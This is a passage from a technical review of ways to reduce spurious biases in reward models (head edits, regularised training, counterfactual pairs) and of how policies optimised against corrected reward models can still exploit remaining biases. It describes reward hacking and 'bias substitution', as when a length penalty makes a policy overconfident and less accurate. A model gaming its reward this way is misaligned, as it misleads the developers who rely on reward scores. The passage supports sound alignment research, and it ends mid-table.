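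A larger gap is that Liu and colleagues report results only on the hard setting. A head that always preferred the plainer answer would score 100% there and 0% on the easy setting, where the right answer has the more elaborate style. The gains therefore can't show that the edited models got better at judging substance. Results on the normal setting, where both answers have the same style, would be much more informative.

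### A weak fine-tuning baseline

For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each reward model on the 157 training pairs from RewardHackBench, mixed with three or five times as many general preference pairs. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and freezes the original weights. HARVE beat both fine-tuned versions on the target subcategories in all eight models.

That is weak evidence that editing beats training. The fine-tuning runs lasted only about 120 to 180 updates, used the same low learning rate for every model, and barely affected some of them. The better version raised the target rate by 1.8 points in the 3B Skywork model and 2.2 in the larger InternLM2 model. In RM-Mistral it added 16.6 points, leaving HARVE only 5.8 points ahead. Fine-tuning did better than HARVE on the non-target subcategories in five of the eight models.

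The baseline also kept the reward head frozen, although HARVE changes only the head. A fairer comparison would train just the head on the same pairs, with a penalty for moving far from w_r. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) shows that this kind of training is practical. It trained only the last layer of a reward model built on Llama 3.2 1B and found that a penalty favoring heads with few non-zero weights improved accuracy.

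Head-only training might not solve the problem either. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied medical classifiers whose last layer had been retrained on a small balanced dataset. Retraining could help the groups on which the classifiers did worst, but the classifiers remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Without a head-only training baseline for reward models, we cannot tell whether HARVE's advantage comes from its hacking directions or just from changing the head.

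### Choosing edits for each dataset

HARVE needs labeled examples of every flaw it repairs, and it applies the same edit everywhere. In September 2026, some of the same researchers, with others, tried to relax both limits in *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). Their method prepares a set of edits in advance, then picks among them for each new dataset without knowing which responses people preferred.

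It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The first stage trains a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between chosen and rejected hidden states in 53,678 preference pairs. In this autoencoder, each attribute has a reserved coordinate, z_a, and two kinds of supervision tie that coordinate to the attribute:

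- Text measurements, such as the difference in word count, teach the coordinate to follow natural variation.
- Controlled rewrites, such as a lengthened and a shortened version of one response, teach it which way is up. Hedging has no rewrites and relies on measurements alone.

An additional coordinate captures whatever the rewrites have in common, to account for the traces that rewriting leaves. HARVE doesn't address this problem.

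The second stage turns each coordinate into an edit. Its direction is the covariance between the hidden state and the coordinate across individual responses, C_a = Cov(h, z_a), and the edited head is

w_a(λ) = w_r − λ (w_r·C_a / C_a·C_a) C_a

This is HARVE's formula for a single direction, with the strength written as λ instead of α and having a similar meaning. The covariance between the score and the attribute is w_r·C_a, and the edit multiplies it by 1 − λ. At λ = 1 the score is no longer linearly correlated with the attribute, and above 1 the correlation reverses.

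*LEACE* suggests a gentler way to get zero covariance with the attribute. Many heads meet this condition, and BiasReducer picks the one closest to w_r. The LEACE version would instead pick the one that changes the *scores* least, which depends on how much the hidden state varies in each direction. Suppose correctness has a variance of 4, tone has a variance of 1, the two are uncorrelated, and C_a is (1, 1). For the toy head (2, 1), BiasReducer's edit at λ = 1 gives (0.5, −0.5) and the LEACE version gives (1.4, −1.4). The second keeps nearly three times as much weight on correctness, and its mean squared change in the scores is 7.2 instead of 11.25. The LEACE version requires an estimate of how all the entries of the hidden state vary together, and 53,678 pairs should be enough for that.

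Liu, Miao and colleagues try values of λ from 0.125 to 2 and choose the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy by more than 2 percentage points on 13,172 validation pairs. Because the change in scores is proportional to λ, this is the largest value tried that meets the accuracy requirement. This rule limits the loss of accuracy but doesn't ensure that the new scores are better.

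The last stage uses the new dataset's responses and original scores to rank the attributes twice, first by how strongly the score varies with each one and then by how much each edit would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks. One version of BiasReducer applies only the top edit. The other combines up to four, and reduces or skips edits if the combination exceeds the accuracy budget.

Selection without labels can target justified preferences. If longer answers really are better in some dataset, a good reward model's scores will vary strongly with length, so length will rank high on the list of things to correct. Only the accuracy budget protects such a preference, and it uses a different dataset.

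### BiasReducer's results

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models on RM-Bench's hard setting, Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench. Arena-StyleConflict has 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from a public site where people vote for the answer they prefer. In each pair, the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting. JudgeBiasBench has seven subsets, each testing one superficial quality, such as an authoritative or sentimental style. The table gives accuracy before and after the combined edits.

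| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard setting | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 1.7B | 60.0 → 66.9 | 22.9 → 39.7 | 73.9 → 75.6 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 48.9 → 54.1 | 36.2 → 43.6 | 70.1 → 78.9 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 44.6 → 55.4 | 20.3 → 56.1 | 63.2 → 76.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 58.3 → 63.9 | 50.7 → 69.6 | 57.8 → 63.7 |
| GRM-Llama-3.1 8B | 50.9 → 63.9 | 34.1 → 45.2 | 70.1 → 74.7 |
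| Mean gain, combined edits | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |
| Mean gain, single edit | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |
| Mean gain, better fine-tuning baseline | +4.2 | +4.8 | +4.6 |

Both versions improved accuracy in all 15 combinations. As with HARVE, RM-Mistral had an unusually large gain, and without it the average gain on Arena-StyleConflict would be 13.5 points instead of 18.0. Even after the edits, the five models agree with the voters on only about half of these pairs.

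A rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, so this benchmark is one-sided in the same way as RM-Bench's hard setting. On the 8B GRM model, the single edit gained 9.2 points on RM-Bench and 8.4 on Arena-StyleConflict with the strength chosen under the accuracy budget. With λ = 1, it gained 22.8 and 22.0. The selection rule presumably excluded λ = 1 because it lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than 2 points. If so, a developer could more than double the gains on these one-sided benchmarks by making the reward model less accurate on ordinary pairs, and the budget is the most valuable part of the method because it limits that loss.

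Choosing a separate edit for each dataset seems to help. This gained 15.7 points on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.0 on JudgeBiasBench, compared with 10.1 and 1.0 for always applying the edit that did best on the validation pairs. On RM-Bench, the fixed edit gained slightly more, 6.6 points compared with 6.2. Selection also needs little data, since 100 pairs from each JudgeBiasBench subset gave the same top attribute as the full data 89% of the time.

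These are favorable conditions, though. The method selects edits using the test responses (without their labels), separately for each JudgeBiasBench subset. Each subset isolates one kind of bias, so the biases are already separated, which helps the method considerably. A developer with a mixed stream of real prompts wouldn't have that separation.

It is less certain that the edits correct the attributes they are named after. For the 1.7B Skywork model, the top-ranked edit on RM-Bench was for sycophancy, and it gained 4.4 points on its own. But the responses in the hard pairs differ in length and formatting, not in whether they agree with the user. In the 8B GRM model, the sycophancy edit gained 11.5 points on Arena-StyleConflict, more than the edit the method selected. The sycophancy coordinate probably also picks up some broader quality of style.

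The ablations support the same conclusion. Removing the text measurements lowered the average correlation between the coordinates and their attributes from 0.55 to 0.17. The combined edits still kept most of their gains on RM-Bench (7.1 of 8.3 points) and Arena-StyleConflict (13.7 of 18.0), but only 2.8 of 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. Naming the directions accurately seems to matter most when a test isolates a particular bias. For general style conflicts, several different directions work nearly as well.

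The choice of C_a matters more. Replacing it with the direction the autoencoder uses to reconstruct the attribute cut the single edit's gains to about half a point on every benchmark. In four of the five models, that edit barely changed accuracy. One explanation is that the reconstruction directions overlap little with the reward head. In that case, even λ = 2 would hardly affect the scores, just as RM-Mistral's hacking directions have little effect until α is large.

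Nobody has compared BiasReducer with HARVE directly, but both papers tested RM-Mistral and the 3B GRM model on RM-Bench's hard setting. For RM-Mistral, the starting accuracies were nearly equal (44.4% and 44.6%), and HARVE gained about twice as much as BiasReducer (20.7 points versus 10.7). HARVE had no accuracy budget, so it may have gained more by editing the reward head more strongly. The GRM results aren't comparable, because Liu and colleagues measured 53.0% before any edit, while Liu, Miao and colleagues measured 48.9% for the same released model. Nearly all of that difference is in math, where the two papers report 36.2% and 25.7%.

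Similar gains are possible without editing the head. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) intervened on sparse-autoencoder features and raised accuracy on the same hard setting by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. They found the features related to formatting mainly in the early layers, whereas HARVE and BiasReducer can act only on what remains of those features in the final hidden state.

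## Keeping spurious features away from the score during training

Head editing starts from a finished reward model whose head already gives weight to the wrong features. Developers can instead change the training so that the head learns to give these features less weight. They can give the unwanted feature its own head, constrain the hidden state, or change the preference pairs. This is more work than editing the head, but training can change the hidden state as well.

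### A separate head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two linear heads on the same hidden state, w_Q for quality and w_L for length. During training, a response's score is the sum of the two outputs, r_Q + r_L, and the ranking loss is the usual one:

L_rank = −log σ((r_Q + r_L)_chosen − (r_Q + r_L)_rejected)

This loss depends only on the sum, so it doesn't determine which head does what. Two penalties separate the heads, where ρ is the correlation between a score and the number of tokens across a training batch:

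L_length = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

L_orth = |w_Q·w_L|

The length penalty pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards a correlation of 1. The other penalty pushes the two weight vectors towards a right angle. A quality head whose weights are all zero would satisfy both penalties, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights.

After training, the length head is discarded and only the quality head's reward, r_Q, is used. The length head is useful during training because it can account for annotators' preference for longer responses, which won 66% of the test pairs. Without it, the ranking loss would push the quality head harder towards other features that correlate with length, such as lists.

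Orthogonal heads don't guarantee uncorrelated scores. If two entries of the hidden state have a correlation of 0.5, the heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but their scores also have a correlation of 0.5. Most of the drop in correlation between score and length comes from the length penalty, which cut the rank correlation from 0.42 to −0.04 without the orthogonality penalty. The full method gave 0.01. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

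Splitting the test pairs by length gives a less flattering picture:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer response is better | Accuracy when the shorter response is better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Length penalty only | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Both penalties | 82.4% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that the full method still scores the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the annotators. So the method clearly favors longer responses even though its scores have a near-zero correlation with length.

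One possible reason is that the penalty compares responses to different prompts, whereas a preference compares two responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 1 and 2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that score 0.5 and 1.5. Length and score are uncorrelated across the four answers, yet the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. The ranking loss allows this because it only compares answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues raise a similar objection to length corrections made after training. These usually remove a correlation pooled over prompts, which may not help a developer choosing among answers to one prompt. Penalising the correlation between differences in score and differences in length within pairs would avoid the problem.

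Separating length from quality also raised the error rate from 13.2% to 17.6% where the longer response was better. Fein and colleagues cite a finding by Bu and colleagues (2025) that methods for separating out length often overcorrect and do poorly downstream.

ODIN requires developers to name the feature in advance and measure it automatically in every response, which is easy for length but hard for sycophancy. It also can't remove length from the hidden state, because the length head has to read it from there. Chen and colleagues argue that training moves length and quality into orthogonal subspaces, but they measured scores and accuracy, not the hidden states.

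### Constraining the hidden state

A new reward head starts with random weights, and its early updates can distort useful features that the transformer learned from ordinary text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this with a method called GRM. They keep the unembedding matrix that the standard recipe removes, and train the model to keep generating text while it learns to score it:

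L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

The simplest version of the text loss was also the most reliable:

L_text = −log σ(β log π(y_chosen | x))

Here π(y_chosen | x) is the probability that the model gives the chosen response, and β is a constant. The weight α is small, 0.01 by default and 0.001 with a linear reward head. (The default head is a small non-linear network, so it has no single w_r.)

GRM needs no extra data and no list of biases. With 40,000 training pairs and a 2B-parameter model, it raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source from 68.8% to 71.5%. The gain was larger on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.7%.

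A comparison with frozen transformers supports the idea that ordinary training damages useful features. With only 8,000 pairs, training the transformer and head together gave 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, while freezing the transformer and training only the head gave 68.8%, and GRM gave 71.9%. With 400,000 pairs, ordinary training did better than freezing the transformer, with 73.4% against 66.4%. Yang and colleagues report only accuracies here, not how far the hidden states moved with and without the text loss.

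Preserving the transformer's features also doesn't determine which of them the head rewards. If annotators tend to choose blunt answers, GRM can learn that preference like any other reward model. The released 3B GRM still scored most of RewardHackBench's legal answers higher after their hedges were removed.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, limit how much information reaches the head. Their encoder turns each response into a set of normal distributions, one per dimension, and the head g reads a random sample s from them. The loss is

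L = −log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) + β(KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

Each KL term measures how far a response's distributions are from a fixed distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A dimension that matches this fixed distribution for every response is just noise and adds nothing to the loss. A dimension that carries information must differ from it, which raises the KL term. Training should therefore keep only information that improves the rankings enough to outweigh the added KL penalty. The best settings were 128 dimensions and β = 0.1.

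This information bottleneck doesn't require a list of spurious features, but it can identify them only through the preference labels. A feature like length is a problem because it predicts those labels, so training favours keeping it. The bottleneck should discard features unrelated to the labels, and weak predictors before strong ones, whether or not those predictors reflect quality.

Miao and colleagues show that policies trained against InfoRM write shorter responses than policies trained against an ordinary reward model, and they take this as evidence that InfoRM filters out length. This evidence is indirect, since many things affect a policy's response length. Training a classifier to predict length from s would test the claim directly.

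They also plotted the compressed representation in two dimensions. Most responses that GPT-4 judged to be hacked lay far from the responses the policy gave before reinforcement learning. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were not reliably hacked responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found the same pattern across four language models and 15 datasets. They measured how far responses lay from ordinary ones with the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction.

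Of the evidence for these training methods, this comes closest to showing a changed representation, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck removed the features that hacking exploits. Hacked responses lie apart from ordinary ones, so the representation must still contain something that distinguishes them, such as repetition or excessive caution. Keeping that information could be useful, because the head can penalise a feature only if the information reaches it.

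### Changing the pairs

In the toy reward model, a training pair with a difference of (0.6, 0.5) gave the head almost as much weight on tone as on correctness. Suppose we add a second pair in which the better answer is again more correct but less authoritative, with a difference of (0.6, −0.5). The pairs' effects on tone cancel, and a head that starts at zero gains weight only on correctness.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, get a similar effect by reusing responses from other prompts. For each prompt, they take its own two responses and four more from two other randomly chosen prompts. The six responses form 15 pairs, which they label by these rules:

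- The original pair keeps its label.
- In the eight pairs with one response of its own and one from another prompt, its own response wins.
- The six pairs with no response of its own are ties.

A feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length, is equally common among winners and losers in the eight mixed pairs. If longer responses win 60% of the original pairs, they win only about 51% of the original and mixed pairs together.

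The developers don't have to name any feature, or even know that a bias exists, but they must assume that a response written for the prompt is always better than one written for another prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and added only the new pairs that an ordinary model judged badly, for a total of 2.4 million.

They also claim to prove that training on these pairs removes any causal effect of such features on the preference. This claim is too strong, because longer responses still win 60% of the original pairs. A model could fit all the data by rewarding length only in on-topic responses. The ties would stop it from rewarding length in off-topic responses, but developers care about comparisons between on-topic ones.

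On RewardBench, the method raised accuracy from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but lowered it from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. To test the effect on a specific spurious feature, Liu, Xiong and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then trained one model with their extra pairs and one without. When they later added the phrase to some of the candidates in best-of-N selection, the model trained with the extra pairs picked fewer of those candidates. This is good evidence that the model relied less on the phrase, which has nothing to do with quality. But the evidence concerns only the model's choices. The model reads both responses at once and outputs "A" or "B", so it has no reward head in which to look for the change.

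*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the qualities that *should* affect the score, rather than those that shouldn't. In its method, CROME, a language model identifies qualities such as factuality and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them at a time. The reward model is trained to prefer an improved answer to the original, and the original to a worsened one. Because rewritten answers are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, traces of rewriting needn't predict the label, whereas they could in RewardHackBench's legal pairs.

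CROME also presents pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

L_tie = −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart. Like the ties in RRM, these only discourage the model from rewarding style in answers to the wrong question, so it can still reward style in answers that address the question.

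With a 9B model that compares two answers directly, CROME scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM. The lead was smaller for models that score each answer separately, 85.5% to 83.5%, and CROME did worse than RRM on hard chat questions. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests on text that was paraphrased or had irrelevant material added, CROME lost 19.8% of its accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%, so most of CROME's advantage on the altered text comes from being more accurate to begin with rather than less sensitive to the changes. As with RRM, the results measure rankings and selected answers, not internal representations.

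Counterfactual fine-tuning, which Bharadwaj and colleagues proposed, continues training an existing reward model on rewritten pairs so that a feature such as jargon no longer predicts the better answer. Developers must know the feature and be able to rewrite answers to change it. Liu, Miao and colleagues tried a similar approach as a baseline for BiasReducer, mixing rewrites that target specific attributes with ordinary pairs. It raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard setting by 2.0 points on average, while fine-tuning on RRM-style pairs raised it by 4.2. The targeted rewrites did better than the RRM-style pairs only for RM-Mistral. However, RM-Bench tests only some of the attributes that the rewrites covered.

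### Training compared with editing

HARVE used 236 labeled pairs to estimate its directions and choose its edit strengths, while ODIN used 22,065 pairs and RRM used 2.4 million. The difference in additional data is smaller for a developer who is training a reward model anyway, because ODIN, GRM and InfoRM reuse the same preference data. Editing doesn't always use less data either, since BiasReducer's autoencoder used more than twice as many pairs as ODIN.

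It is clearer that these training methods take more compute than an edit, which requires computing hidden states for its examples and then doing some arithmetic on one vector. Training a 7B GRM model on 40,000 pairs took about 94 GPU hours, even though Yang and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices. RRM requires more than three times as many training pairs as the original dataset, and millions of candidate pairs must be processed to select them. CROME requires a language model to write and check its pairs.

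Edits are also easier to reverse than retraining. A developer can restore the old head, or weaken one correction without changing the others. After retraining, the developer can restore an earlier version of the whole model but can't easily undo a single correction. ODIN is a partial exception if the developer saves the length head, because adding back a fraction of r_L would restore some of the reward for length.

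Training has an advantage over editing the head when the final hidden state lacks the information needed to judge an answer. If the state doesn't distinguish real citations from invented ones, no change to the head can make the score depend on the difference, but training on suitable pairs might teach the transformer to represent it. To test whether a new training method changes what the transformer represents, researchers could train two reward models on the same data, one with the method and one without. They could then compare how well a classifier detects the feature in each model's final hidden state and how much each score changes with the feature. With a head on sparse features, as in SARM, they could also compare the weights on individual features. If the feature were equally detectable in both models but affected the score less with the new method, the method would have achieved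 much the same result as an edit, with more computation.

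## What happens when a language model is optimised against a corrected reward model

All the evidence for HARVE comes from ranking fixed pairs of existing answers. A policy trained against the corrected reward model writes new answers, and training moves it towards whatever that model still overrates.

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀, the best possible policy has a simple form:

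π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1, and one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers has an unusual flaw that makes the reward model score it 5 points above all the others. Since e^5 is about 148, optimisation raises the share of flawed answers from 0.1% to 13%. If the lead is 8 points, the share reaches 75%. A benchmark of 1,000 answers from the starting policy would contain only about one with the flaw.

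The formula also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect rankings. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Corrections can change this scale. For example, nulling the hedging direction shrank the score gaps in one Skywork model. If every gap shrank by the same factor, a policy trained with the same β would stay much closer to its starting point. Some training algorithms divide rewards by their spread in each batch, which largely cancels a uniform change.

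HARVE's edit strengths are all above 1, so they reverse the reward for moving along a hacking direction. At RM-Mistral's strength of 2.5, a move that used to add 1 point now subtracts 1.5, and the same move in the opposite direction adds 1.5. This helps the gold answer outscore the other answer in fixed pairs, but a policy could keep increasing its reward by moving in the opposite direction, for example by adding hedges that no lawyer would want.

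*Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy, even when the reward model has not been corrected. In a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

In May 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution* gave a formal account of how a correction can move optimisation pressure from one bias to another. It starts with a set of answers used for measurement, called the audit set, and fits the score as a weighted sum of features such as length and confidence:

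r ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + g_Kφ_K

Each φ measures one feature, and its coefficient g measures how strongly the reward model relies linearly on that feature. The least-squares solution is g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[Φr], where Φ is the list of features and E is the average over the audit set. A different audit set can therefore give different coefficients for the same reward model.

A single-axis correction is any change that brings one chosen coefficient closer to zero. The simplest version subtracts that feature's fitted contribution:

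r′ = r − g_i φ_i

Refitting r′ on the same audit set gives a coefficient of exactly zero for feature i and leaves the others unchanged. A check of the target feature on that set will therefore always pass, regardless of how the correction later affects a policy. Probe nulling also counts as a single-axis correction if it reduces reliance on its target, even though it may change other coefficients.

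How correcting a reward model affects a policy depends on which features occur together in the answers the policy can write. Suppose the true reward is correctness, but the reward model scores an answer as length + confidence + correctness, with each feature measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Suppose also that the starting policy's longer answers hedge more and are more thorough, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and +0.3 with correctness. Confidence and correctness are uncorrelated.

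If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, the optimised policy's average for a feature is that feature's weight plus each other feature's weight multiplied by the correlation between the two features. The table shows these averages before and after the correction removes length from the score.

| Feature | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 |
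| Confidence | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correctness | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 1.0 |

The correction stops the policy from writing long answers, but confidence doubles and correctness falls. The weight on confidence does not change. The reward for length had kept confidence down, because longer answers hedge more, and had also raised correctness.

### The possible outcomes

The paper classifies a correction by comparing the policies optimised before and after it, checking whether the true reward changed and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the corrected one changed. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to the true reward once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

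| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The worked example is a case of harmful bias substitution. The paper's definition counts a change in the second bias in either direction, although "substitution" ordinarily implies that it grows. In one of the paper's simulations, length and a second spurious feature are positively correlated, so removing the reward for length also reduces the second feature, from about 0.43 to 0.28. The true reward falls too, and the paper classes this as harmful substitution even though both biases shrank.

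### Why a fixed audit set can't tell the outcomes apart

The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed audit set can always distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the audit set includes the true reward of every answer. The proof constructs four starting policies that lead to four different outcomes with the same reward model, correction and audit set.

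Changing the two correlations in the worked example gives the same result:

| Length and confidence | Length and correctness | Confidence, before → after | Correctness, before → after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.7 → 1.0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.7 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
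| 0 | +0.3 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting policy. Accuracy, win rate and any other audit score would be the same in all four, because none of them depends on the starting policy.

The proof holds only if the audit answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If a developer sampled them from that policy and knew their true quality, the developer could see the correlations in the table and even predict the optimised policy's averages by weighting each answer by e^(r/β). Under strong optimisation, this prediction would be unreliable in practice because the answers that matter most would hardly ever appear in the sample.

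The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, not how often a correction that looks good on a benchmark harms a real policy.

A companion theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and all the spurious features under both optimised policies. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it requires a complete list of spurious features. With a partial list, the developer can rule out substitution only onto the listed features.

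The choice of audit set can even reverse a correction. In another simulation, the score depends on length and length squared. An audit set centred on the starting policy's average length gives a coefficient of 1.0 for length, while one centred 1.5 standard deviations lower gives −1.4. Subtracting this negative contribution increases the reward for length. With the same reward model and starting policy, the true reward falls by 0.10 after the correction based on the first audit set and rises by 0.14 after the correction based on the second.

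Few published methods are reported with the measurements that the companion theorem requires. Of the 30 mitigation papers that *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys, five contain a setting in which the true reward fell, counting failures found in the survey's own re-tests. Twelve others report an improvement in an optimised policy but don't track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 don't measure the change in true reward under an optimised policy.

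### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

To look for substitution in real training, the paper used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward came from the 8B Llama version of Skywork-V2 minus a length penalty:

reward = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

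The researchers trained for 600 steps with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, using four random seeds for each value. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

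The AUC measures how well the policy's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty worked.

Training without the penalty barely changed confidence, its AUC or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage rather than reinforcement learning in general.

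The paper attributes the rise in confidence to the length penalty, which it says discourages hedging. This is plausible, because hedges use tokens, and Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model already penalised hedges heavily. But the rise in confidence is small next to the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to work out or qualify a response, in which case much of the harm is ordinary overcorrection. Asking the unpenalised policy for answers of about 170 tokens could help separate these explanations by showing whether its confidence and accuracy change in the same way.

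The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about editing a reward head. The penalty applies to every token, and the researchers set its size by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model relies on length. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens raises the reward by 2.7 points whatever their content. The reward model also already preferred concise answers in the math test before the penalty was added. A head edit that removes a specific preference for padding could have milder side effects.

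A correlation between two features makes it possible for a policy to substitute one for the other, but doesn't guarantee it. In the GRPO runs, the length penalty caused no significant change in how often the policy gave in to a user, although sycophancy was another likely substitute. The paper examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using posts where other users had blamed the poster. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and prompt, so a length penalty might be expected to favour them.

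### Best-of-64 selection with corrected reward models

Best-of-N selection is a milder test than policy training because it can only choose among answers the starting policy already generates. Fein and colleagues used it to compare probe nulling with a length calibration by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The length probe is the difference in average hidden state between long and short answers, using the two longest and two shortest for each of 293 prompts. Both corrections were then tested on 512 other prompts. The table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, and the win rate of the selected answers against those chosen by the original reward model. An automated judge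 decides the wins, with an adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Original correlation | Correlation, nulled | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, nulled | Win rate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
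| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Nulling reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the win rate for four of the five reward models. However, the average win rate was only 51.1%, or 50.3% without DeBERTa, the oldest and most length-biased model.

AllenAI's model shows most clearly that reducing a measured bias can make the selected answers worse. Nulling brought the model's correlation with length close to zero, but the answers it selected won only 46.2% of the time. The probe compared long answers with short ones without matching them for quality, so nulling may have removed information that this reward model was using well.

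On math problems from GSM8K, nulling raised average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four reward models changed by at most 0.2 points. Their scores were already almost uncorrelated with length on these problems, so nulling had little to correct.

*Reward Bias Substitution* uses the same two corrections and five reward models to show that a failed correction can pass an audit. The failures it describes in detail match the figures for calibration, not the probe. When the researchers pooled answers to all prompts, calibration cut the average correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037, which looked like a clear success. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it left all four newer models preferring shorter answers on AlpacaEval, three of them with a stronger length preference than they had originally. The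 pooled correlation hid this preference, as it did with ODIN's length penalty. Calibration also lowered GSM8K accuracy for AllenAI's model by 3.6 points.

The paper reports four gains and one loss for probe nulling, which matches the win rates above. This is fairly good evidence that nulling can still help when the reward model is used to select answers, but neither paper reports what happened to confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers. The loss on AllenAI's model could therefore be due to either overcorrection or substitution.

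### Training policies on an edited reward head

Liu, Miao and colleagues applied BiasReducer's combined edits to RM-Mistral, then used GRPO to train one policy with the original reward head and another with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' answers for quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, where lower scores are better.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
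|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
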